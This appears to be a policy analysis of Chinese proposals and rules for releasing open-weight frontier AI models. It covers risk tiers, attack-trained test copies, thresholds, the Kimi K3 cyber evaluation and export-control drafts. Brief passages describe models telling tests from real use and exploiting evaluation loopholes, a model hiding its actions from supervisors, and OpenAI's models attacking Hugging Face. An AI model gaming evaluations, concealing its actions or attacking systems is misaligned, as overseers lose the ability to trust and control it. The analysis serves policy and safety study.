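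### Green, yellow and red zones

The most detailed Chinese proposal is the 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues, which sorts models into zones and assigns each zone a form of release. It covers only open models near the frontier, so it doesn't apply to most open models on Hugging Face.

In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights with documentation and a way for users to report problems. To qualify, the model must remain acceptably safe even after someone has removed its refusals or trained it for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages or to selected users, or hosts it while deciding whether to release the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release and re-evaluates the model. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining measures are those outside the model.

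The boundaries are the yellow lines (early warnings) and red lines (unacceptable outcomes) in a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The red lines cover cyber attacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Tse and colleagues left loss of control off their own list of risks but adopted the framework's red line for it, so a model that crossed that line would still go unpublished.

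They assess an open model on four factors together: the settings in which people will use it, who might cause harm with it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three outweigh society's ability to withstand the harm. They ask for an overall judgement and give no formula or numbers.

The fourth consideration raises a problem that they do not resolve. They write that the same model may be above or below the threshold depending on the resilience of "the receiving society". A company can offer a hosted service in some countries and not others, but people in every country can get published weights. If China's hospitals have repaired their systems and those of a poorer country have not, a judgement based on Chinese resilience would leave the poorer country at risk. For an open release, the resilience of the least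 prepared society should count most, which would make the green zone much smaller.

Under this proposal, the amount of testing a model needs depends on its marginal risk. A model that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only simplified tests. The proposal gives no figure for "well below", so a company could argue for either standardised or simplified tests for GLM-5.3, which was six or seven months behind on cyber attacks.

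A model's position on this scale also depends on how capable other models are. If American laboratories release much stronger closed models next month, a Chinese model drops to a lighter level of testing even though it can do as much damage as before.

| Proposal | Measure | Tiers | Who decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law, 2023 to 2025 | Importance and potential harm | Filing, or a permit | A national AI authority | None, an expert draft |
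| Chen Bing, 2026 | Strategic importance and national security | Filing; export controls and assessment; closed in principle | A regulator, not specified | None, a speech |
| Huang Li, 2026 | Help with weapons or finding vulnerabilities | Publication allowed or barred | The government | None, a journal article |
| Tse and colleagues, 2026 | Tests of altered copies, judged with three other factors | Full, restricted or suspended release | Mainly the developer | None, voluntary |

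### Three imagined models

Suppose a company adopts the zones and sets its own thresholds on a hacking test, with the yellow line at 30 per cent and the red line at 50. It then considers three models, judging each by the score of a copy that testers have trained for attacks.

The first is a small translation model that fits on a phone. It completes 2 per cent of the hacking tasks before the attack training and 4 per cent after it. Many open models do far better, so an attacker would gain nothing from it. It belongs in the green zone, and the company publishes it.

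The second is a strong general model. It refuses most of the tasks and completes 12 per cent, which would put it in the green zone if the company tested only the version it meant to release. The attack-trained copy completes 38 per cent, so the model is in the yellow zone. But the best open model already available completes 36 per cent after the same training, and two more percentage points will hardly change what attackers can do. One company might publish the weights after a few weeks of outside testing, while another might keep the model on its own service. Tse and colleagues accept that "different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model", but a rival or a regulator could not easily tell whether a company had followed the framework.

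The third model finds serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Its attack-trained copy scores 64 per cent, far above anything available, so the model is in the red zone and the company suspends the release. The company can still host the model for the software's maintainers. If the model has found 1,200 flaws and the maintainers repair 200 a month, clearing the list will take six months. With the software better protected, the company could then re-evaluate the model and might move it to the yellow zone. But repairs protect only those who install them, and a model this capable will keep finding flaws in new programs, so the suspension could last much longer.

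The other proposals would treat the three models roughly as follows, if a regulator read them in the most natural way.

| Model | Tse and colleagues | Chen Bing | Huang Li | Model AI Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small translation model | Full release | Filing | Release | Filing after launch |
| Strong general model | Staged or restricted release | Export controls and security assessment | Probably barred, because it can find some flaws | Permit, if the authority lists it |
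| Finder of serious flaws | Suspended | Closed, or opened within narrow limits | Barred | Permit, if listed, and then probably a hosted service only |

Chinese scientists and legal scholars agree about small models and largely agree about models that find software flaws. They differ most over strong general-purpose models, which resemble the flagship models that Chinese companies have been publishing. A tiered rule would therefore leave much of the current dispute to whoever classifies these models.

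### Abilities that appear after release

Testing an altered copy is better than testing only the released version. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary questions and answers give only a lower bound on what a model could do in the worst case, while attempts to tamper with it come closer to the upper bound. They suggest trying many things a downloader could do, including training the model further, editing its weights, merging it with another model, compressing it, and using it to teach a different one.

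No developer can test every combination. A company may spend a thousand hours testing, but after release thousands of people can go on experimenting for years and attach tools that did not exist when the company ran its tests. Suppose the strong general model had scored 28 per cent after attack training, just inside the green zone, and better tools then raised its score by one point a month. It would reach the yellow line after two months, when the company could no longer withhold its weights.

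Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change the training data, the model's design, its tools or the form of release. If someone else changes the model, a new test can still warn hospitals and software firms, but it cannot lead to a stricter form of release.

Models may also behave differently during a test. Tse and colleagues cite findings that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which small, well-meant changes weakened a model's safety and standard tests often failed to detect this. A wide margin below the threshold helps with all these problems, but it also leads companies to withhold more models that would have done no harm.

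### Thresholds that go out of date

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory found no model above its yellow line for cyber attacks. By February 2026, when it released the next edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, it had added 17 harder scenarios to its hacking test. The laboratory had conceded in the first edition that its list of risks might miss future developments. In July 2026 Concordia AI launched a new version of its risk monitoring platform and reported, in a headline in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

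An early warning is useful only if some models fall between the yellow line and the red one, and a developer's models may skip that range. In Z.ai's own tests, scores for turning known flaws into attacks rose from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. If the yellow line were at 30 per cent and the red line at 50, the company's models would have gone from green to red in a single version, leaving no yellow-zone model on which to practise staged release or improve safeguards. A developer can reduce this problem by testing during training, while it can still change its plans.

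A threshold can also become too strict. Once software firms have repaired the flaws that a model can find, the model is less dangerous, and a fixed threshold would keep it closed unnecessarily. Tse and colleagues say that collective safety efforts might justify raising the threshold over time, and that developers should review whether the build-up of small risks calls for lowering it.

A threshold is harder to revise if it is written into law. The Model AI Law would require the authority to publish its first list at least six months before the law took effect and update it periodically. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by about six months. The law could instead specify who decides and how often they must review the list, and leave the scores to technical standards. That would keep the thresholds current, but it would also give the officials or experts who write the standards most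 of the power over what companies may publish.

### Developers who test themselves

A company that wants to release a model's weights benefits from a low score, and it can get one without lying. Suppose release requires a score below 40, the altered model's true score is 42, and results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points. The model would pass a single test about 31 per cent of the time. If the company ran the test five times and reported only the lowest result, it would pass about 84 per cent of the time. The company could also put little effort into training the altered copy, and outsiders would not know how much more capable a determined attacker could make it.

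Tse and colleagues recommend audits in which outsiders get full access to the weights, and they would let vetted auditors examine models in the yellow zone. But they explicitly call for a third-party audit only for models that surpass the closed frontier. No model met that condition in December 2026, when the best Chinese open model was about three months behind. Requiring an audit of any model whose altered copy came near a yellow line would be more useful.

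China has organisations that could evaluate models' capabilities. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The newsletter also reports that the academy observed that Chinese evaluations focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions.

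Evaluations of a model's political content and of its dangerous capabilities both check *anquan*, so a law that only required an "*anquan* assessment" before release would guarantee very little. A tester who follows the usual Chinese emphasis on content might pass a model that avoids forbidden political statements but can hack into a hospital's computers, and might fail a harmless translation model because it accurately translates a banned text. Legislators would have to name the abilities that testers must measure.

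Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release weights. If each developer chooses its own tests, even an honest one may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The researchers point to Meta, which released its most advanced open models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

### Foreign models that stay downloadable

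Chinese law can bind Chinese developers, but it cannot remove a foreign model from the internet. The Model AI Law would let the authority restrict foreign AI inside China if it harmed national security or the rights of Chinese citizens. That could stop a Chinese firm from selling a product built on such a model, but it would not stop a criminal who already has the weights from using them.

How much a Chinese rule could achieve depends on how far Chinese open models lead American ones. In early December 2026, the best American open model was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than the best Chinese one. If every leading Chinese company withheld its strongest weights, defenders would gain about twelve weeks, provided American companies did not speed up to fill the gap. The gain would be modest, but useful if software firms used the time to fix their software. It would disappear once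 American open models caught up with Chinese ones.

Chinese companies would bear most of the burden, and they could reasonably ask for an exception when an equally capable foreign model is already available, because a second such model usually adds little marginal risk. But as soon as one developer anywhere released a dangerous model, the exception would apply to every other developer with an equally capable one. The least careful company would in effect set the threshold for all of them, and each government would have a reason to wait for another country's company to release first.

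Governments could limit this, even if their laws differed, by agreeing on a shared test and promising to hold back models above the same threshold. Because Chinese and American companies publish the strongest open models, an agreement between those two countries would cover most of the problem for now.

### What each side would get

If release depended on a model's capability, the safety scientists would get their main demand, that developers look for dangers while they can still withhold the weights. The defenders of openness would keep free release for nearly all models and get a definite standard to meet, which is better than a general suspicion of open weights.

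The two sides are closer on what to measure than their public statements suggest. Fu, Jia and Peng (2026), in *人工智能开源的价值、风险与生态治理研究* ("Research on the Value, Risks and Ecosystem Governance of Open-Source AI"), defend openness by arguing that open-source AI has not produced any "incremental risk". They want to base governance on that concept and object to treating open-source AI as a separate, static object of regulation. Tse and colleagues also make added risk part of the decision, so the two sides could agree on an experiment. Researchers would train copies of the new model and the best available open model for attacks, then give both to people of equal skill. If the new model helped no more than the existing one, a safety scientist would have little reason to oppose its release because of misuse.

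They would probably disagree about who can use the strongest models. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the most advanced models currently changes little. He argued that most people lack the computing power to run them at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This is a fair point about threats to the state, but it is less reassuring for a hospital, because an attacker who rents a few machines for a week can do it a great deal of damage.

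Tiered rules also cannot resolve the concern, raised by the companies, that a few firms will control AI. They would first restrict the strongest models, which are the ones that people with this concern want open. Z.ai's argument that defenders need an "open shield" conflicts with the red zone in the same way. A hosted version for software maintainers would give these defenders much of what they need, but they would depend on the company to approve them and keep the service running.

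The hardest cases to settle are those with inconclusive test results. If the red line is 50 and an altered copy scores somewhere between 35 and 55, the safety scientists would have the company wait. Fu, Jia and Peng's approach seems to favour release until somebody demonstrates an added risk. A time limit might bring the two positions closer. The company could hold the weights for three months while outsiders tested the model, then publish them unless the testers had found a specific danger. This would protect the defenders from an indefinite delay, but the safety scientists would have to accept that some dangers take longer than three months to find.

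## How the government weighs openness against control

These proposals will bind companies only if the Chinese government adopts them, and the government has so far asked for both openness and control. President Xi Jinping asked for both in a speech on 17 July 2026, so companies that favour publishing weights and safety scientists who favour caution can both quote him accurately. Three months later the Ministry of Commerce proposed export licences for the largest models, but promised to grant them automatically to companies that publish the weights.

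### What Xi said in Shanghai

In the first of four points in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) urged the World AI Conference to seize a historic opportunity to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The surrounding sentences are about economic growth, such as upgrading old industries and planning new ones, and he did not mention weights or frontier models. Webster traces the Chinese phrase to a 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters could not have had large language models in mind. A company may fairly take the phrase as approval of its current practice, but Xi did not promise that it could publish every future model.

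His second point was about risk. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, and for preventing malicious use and keeping AI under human control. He also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security or put their own security above that of others. He presumably meant the American chip controls, though foreign critics could make the same objection to the export limits his own government was then discussing.

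Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary" risks, in Chinese *neisheng* (内生), which grow from within, and *yansheng* (衍生), which derive from something else. When the Ministry of Commerce used the same pair in October, Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* translated them as risks inherent in AI and risks arising from its use. If Xi meant the same, a model that hides its actions from its supervisors is an inherent risk, and a criminal using a model to hack a hospital is a secondary one. Xi did not make the connection to publishing weights, but it affects both risks, because every copy of the model has the same fault and no one monitors the criminal's copy.

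The official English version of Xi's remarks is weaker than the Chinese in two places, as the bilingual text published by Yunnan province's foreign affairs office (2026) shows. Near the end, Xi said in Chinese that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control (失控). In the English, he asks only that they "constantly refine" these measures, with no link to the pace of progress. He also said in Chinese that China always gives development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重), so that neither automatically takes priority, but the translators wrote that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

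### How outsiders read the speech

Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He interprets the speech as a version of Xi's 2014 formula that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. He writes that officials know the two can conflict but insist on having both.

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, points out that Xi's speech was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised it at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. But she doubts that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. Chinese officials have used "controllable" to refer to political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology.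 The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal carried an essay in which human control seemed to include preserving people's own judgement and power.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing will not give up open source yet, because the popularity of Chinese models offers a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But she expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

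Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or list it with other topics, whereas Xi made his warning the second point. He had also discussed safety at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu attributes the change to Chinese models now being close enough to the frontier for the dangers to seem real, but she does not claim to know whether it is sincere.

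These readings are mostly compatible, since a government could be undecided, newly worried about AI and eager to win foreign users at the same time. Schaefer's is the most useful because it makes a forecast that events could prove wrong. By mid-November the government had proposed rules on what companies may send abroad, which fits half of her forecast. But those rules rely more on a model's size and ranking than on any test of how it could be misused.

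*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) also records conflicting impressions among foreign visitors to the conference. Paul Triolo, who describes mainly safety panels and research institutes, calls Xi's remarks groundbreaking and reports that a leading safety researcher joked that he could have written them. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in China still means security and control of information. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to get nowhere with Beijing, and thinks cooperation against criminals who misuse AI has a better chance. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers openness a long-term commitment that includes sharing know-how and infrastructure as well as publishing weights. If she is right, Beijing could withhold the weights of the strongest models and still claim to be open.

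Published Chinese commentary on the speech is less helpful. In *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径* (2026) ("Interpreting an Important Path to Better Global AI Governance"), Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University recommends opening source code and giving development and security equal weight. Jiang restates Xi's position but doesn't say what to do when development and security conflict.

### Kimi K3, before and after its weights came out

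Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke. The Wire China (2026) reports that within a day it became the first Chinese model to overtake Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). At first, people could use K3 only as a hosted service. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July, so it had up to eleven days after the announcement to decide against releasing them.

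The American and British testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Outside evaluations rarely appear, as this one did, while the developer can still withhold the weights. The testers gave K3 41 known flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, and measured how far it got towards a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, though it never managed to run code of its own choosing. GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June, scored 24 per cent.

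The testers also used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Given initial access, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

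K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance, ten attempts will produce at least one success about 65 per cent of the time. In a well-guarded network, failed attempts might alert the defenders before one succeeds. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalise a model for triggering alerts, so the testers concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own.

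K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) warned that people who run their own copies would not be subject to any provider's guardrails. That is right, but the safeguards had apparently offered little protection against such attacks anyway. The more important loss was that Moonshot could no longer notice an attack or later strengthen the safeguards for every user.

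Moonshot went ahead and published the weights by the end of July. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the company published a technical report with them. Webster infers that Beijing did not consider K3 an unacceptable risk, since the government could have stopped the release. That inference is reasonable given how famous the model was, but it doesn't show that any official had assessed the model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the best equipped institution in China to do so, but Triolo found little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand a company's model before release.

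Chinese comments on K3 were mainly about its success. A woman at Moonshot's stand told one of DigiChina's contributors that it was "the next DeepSeek moment". No named Chinese safety scientist is known to have said whether Moonshot should have published the weights. The closest thing to an expert defence is the Z.ai engineer's remark to Cheung and Wang that summer that publishing the most advanced weights changes little for now.

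### What could make Beijing restrict releases

Webster considers four developments that might change the government's mind: dissidents using open models, cyber attacks, biological or chemical weapons, and an incident that American laboratories encounter first.

He thinks fear of dissent is an unlikely reason for the government to restrict open weights. Chinese citizens must identify themselves to get online and use the large platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used a model to organise protests. He adds that models are trained to be somewhat politically cautious before release and that the best ones need very expensive machines. Those two points are weaker, because users can train away political caution much as they can train away refusals, and small models run on a desktop computer. But dissidents can already produce enough text. They lack a way to reach millions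 of people without being caught, and a downloaded model does not give them one. Graylin's contacts confirm that regulators care a great deal about political content, but regulators can police it on the platforms regardless of who holds the weights.

Cyber attacks are a more likely reason for the government to restrict open models. In 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for years, including one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic let only trusted organisations use Mythos and later made a weaker version for the public. An open Chinese model with the same skill would also be available to anyone who wanted to attack China. Chan (2026) wrote at the end of July, in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, that such a model might be "around the corner".

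Webster is not sure even this would be enough. China is already vulnerable to American spies, who do not need a Chinese model. Other attackers would also need skill, computing power and a motive, and he asks whether any group has all of these and lacks only a better open model. There may be few such groups today, but there will be more as models do more of the skilled work. K3 got through a whole simulated network without human help. China's reputation is also at risk, and Webster compares the blame that would follow a catastrophe caused by a Chinese model to the recriminations over Covid.

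Of the four possible reasons, the government has visibly begun to act on only one, cyber attacks. In October it proposed banning exports of AI technology for writing and altering malicious code, and restricting exports of AI technology for finding software flaws.

A biological or chemical threat would probably have to appear in some dramatic form before Beijing acted on it. Graylin and colleagues found little attention to such weapons among the people they met. Webster suggests that a demonstration, preferably in a laboratory, could get the leaders' attention, but that they might respond by requiring safer training instead of banning open release. The evidence on filtering biology out of training data supports him, so Beijing would have a real alternative to closing the models, though it would not have an equally good one for hacking.

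#### Waiting for the Americans to meet the danger first

Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first because they are ahead. China could then block its own next release or require a specific fix. This approach is sensible for a country that is behind, but it works only if the warning comes early enough and the danger can appear in America.

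The lag is only about half a year for hacking, and shorter on general tests. Chinese officials were already consulting companies about export limits in June 2026, and five months later the new rules were still a draft. At that speed, a formal rule would arrive too late for most dangers. Officials can act much faster by phoning a company, and the state may also own shares in it. According to Graylin, the state now owns part of DeepSeek.

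Open release also creates dangers of its own, such as a hidden fault that spreads from one open model to thousands of products. American companies keep their best models closed, so they might not encounter this problem before Chinese companies do.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July was close to a real test of the government's position. Moonshot still published K3's weights within weeks, and Alibaba published its largest model in August, so the government evidently did not see the attack as a reason to stop them. Chinese companies could also easily see it as a reason to release weights, since Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to investigate. Z.ai argued this a month later when it called for an "open shield".

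Mythos seems to have impressed officials more. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that they saw Washington working with companies to control dangerous tools such as Mythos and wanted similar power. This is an informed guess about their thinking, and the experts Webster quotes are unnamed. Some of Graylin's Chinese contacts blamed American policy for part of the danger. They argued that laboratories short of chips cut corners on testing, and that Washington would let them have more computing power if it really cared about safety. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but testing does compete with training for the same machines.

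### Where the reports of export limits came from

Articles about Chinese plans to restrict foreign access to AI models are based on two reports. Reuters published the first on 7 July, ten days before Xi's speech. According to Knobloch's *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*, Reuters relied on three people familiar with the talks. The Ministry of Commerce had led meetings between officials and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* notes that the officials discussed both open and closed models, and that curbs could damage Beijing's offer of cheap AI to poorer countries.

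The Financial Times published the second report on 21 July, four days after the speech. Its headline, which the Hoover Institution (2026) reproduces, was about stopping the West from acquiring Chinese technology and star start-ups. According to TechRepublic's summary, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, officials were considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models while still letting them use those models online. The officials also discussed limits on sending training data abroad.

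Both reports described the same ministry consulting some of the same companies, so the reporters may have heard about one set of talks from different people. Even so, the October draft confirmed much of what they reported.

In between, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin in Shanghai that the government was not pressing them to close their weights. They said Alibaba had released closed models for business reasons. Graylin offers three possible explanations: the laboratories had not been told, officials disagreed, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general move to closed weights.

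The first explanation could be true of some of them. Reuters named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, but the accounts of its report do not mention DeepSeek or Moonshot. The last explanation now looks best, because the draft is more lenient toward publication than toward almost any other way of sending a model abroad. A company can also truthfully say that nobody has told it to close its models if an official has only asked what it would think of a rule. And a chief executive with foreign customers would be unlikely to tell a foreign visitor that the government was pressuring him.

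### The October draft

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026"), which proposed 40 additions to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment. Effective immediately, however, a company must register before it transfers a listed technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or passes into foreign control.

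ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes rules that would require a licence for a large model if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranked among the world's top ten. The controls would apply to the model's weights, source code, design and training methods. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached 10²⁶ operations, since the largest training runs used about a fifth of that computing power. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's largest Qwen models have more than 2 trillion weights.

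A model can meet one of these thresholds but not another because many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights at a time. One Qwen model has 2.4 trillion weights but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion for each fragment of text. If its developer trained it on 30 trillion fragments, it would reach only about a sixth of the first threshold, though it is well over the second. A company could stay under the second threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights, but it would also have to keep the model out of the top ten, and the ministry's rankings include overall ability, number of uses, safety and training efficiency.

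A model's training data can also bring it under the controls. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* ("The Revised Technology Export Catalogue, Part One"), explains that the draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive official category. Models trained on "important data", one level down, would need a licence unless that data made up at most 0.1 per cent of the total and the company met further conditions. A company might therefore need permission to send weights abroad even if the data never left China.

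The treatment of a covered model depends mostly on how the company sends it abroad. The table is based on the ministry's answers to reporters, as published by the news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026), and on ChinaTalk's reading of the rule on ownership.

| What the company does with a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, an app or its own online service | No export licence |
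| Runs the model abroad on its own cloud | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence |
| Comes under foreign ownership | Licence |
| Leaves online the weights it has already published | Outside the controls |

The ministry described the automatic licence as more or less "report and export" (即报即出). The licence presumably would not apply to the six AI technologies on the banned list, including the one for malicious code. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution that the special treatment of open source is only proposed, so companies cannot yet rely on it.

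### Safety, or keeping technology at home

The ministry gives safety as its first reason. In its answers, which the technology site ITHome (2026) reprinted in full, it borrows Xi's phrase about inherent and secondary risks. It warns that non-state groups or malicious organisations could misuse AI technology that can attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems. The two items on hacking fit this explanation well.

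Much of the rest of the draft does not concern safety. Having many users or being trained efficiently makes a model more valuable but no more dangerous. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list when they become outdated, whereas a safety regulator would remove them when they became harmless. The list includes advanced solar cells as well as AI models. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026) ("Whom Do China's Tighter Export Bans Target?"), a commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01, welcomes the draft as a way of guarding the family property (护家底) now that China has technologies that other countries want.

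Other measures from 2026 suggest the same motive. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), government agencies began requiring leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek in May to get permission before travelling abroad. This requirement keeps knowledge in the country but doesn't stop a criminal from downloading weights. ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign ownership with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed.

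ChinaTalk also warns against separating fear of theft too sharply from fear of misuse, because Xi Jinping said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property is a matter of national security. The word *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, covers both stolen designs and hacked hospitals. In practice, though, an official who fears theft will worry about an innovative training method, while one who fears misuse will worry about a mediocre model that is good at working with viruses.

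Neither preventing misuse nor keeping technology at home explains why publication gets an automatic licence. Suppose Z.ai has a covered model that is good at hacking. If it installs the weights on one German car maker's machines under contract, it needs an ordinary licence. If it publishes the same weights for anyone to download, it gets the licence automatically. Publication is worse for preventing misuse, because the German firm can at least be identified and located, and it is also worse for keeping technology at home. The provision makes sense only if officials, in line with Xi's call to encourage open source, value benefits of open release such as foreign users, influence and developers' goodwill enough to accept some loss on both counts.

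The automatic licence would still give the government notice before a release, which it now lacks. The ministry's answers do not mention any power to refuse or delay a release that a company has reported, but ministers could later replace the automatic licence with conditions such as the tiered rules that legal scholars have proposed. For now, officials would learn little about a model's dangers. The temporary registration form asks mainly who is exporting, who will receive the technology, what it is for and how much money is involved. The question about the recipient hardly makes sense for open weights, which anyone can download. Nor could an official tell from the completed form whether a copy of the model, once trained for attacks, could break into a hospital's computer systems.

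### Since October

The state quickly reassured companies. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and another start-up, MiniMax, had completed their registration. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the registrations covered both releasing models openly and licensing them for use abroad. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account as saying companies could carry on with their business "as usual". The account had reason to reassure foreign customers, but two registrations within a week suggest that the process was not much of an obstacle.

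The draft also gave laboratories with very large models an incentive to release them before the final rule because, as ChinaTalk points out, weights already published would stay outside the controls. A safety scientist would want them to take longer, since a rushed release leaves less time for testing. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the announcement, but nothing indicates that the draft led it to bring the date forward.

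On 17 November, two days after the comment period ended, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft. The ministry had said that China wanted talks with other countries about the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. In July, DigiChina contributor Lu had hoped that safety would be one of the few subjects on which Chinese and American interests overlap. The two governments could agree to warn each other about incidents, but agreeing to withhold model weights would be harder for Beijing, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models and would lose the most.
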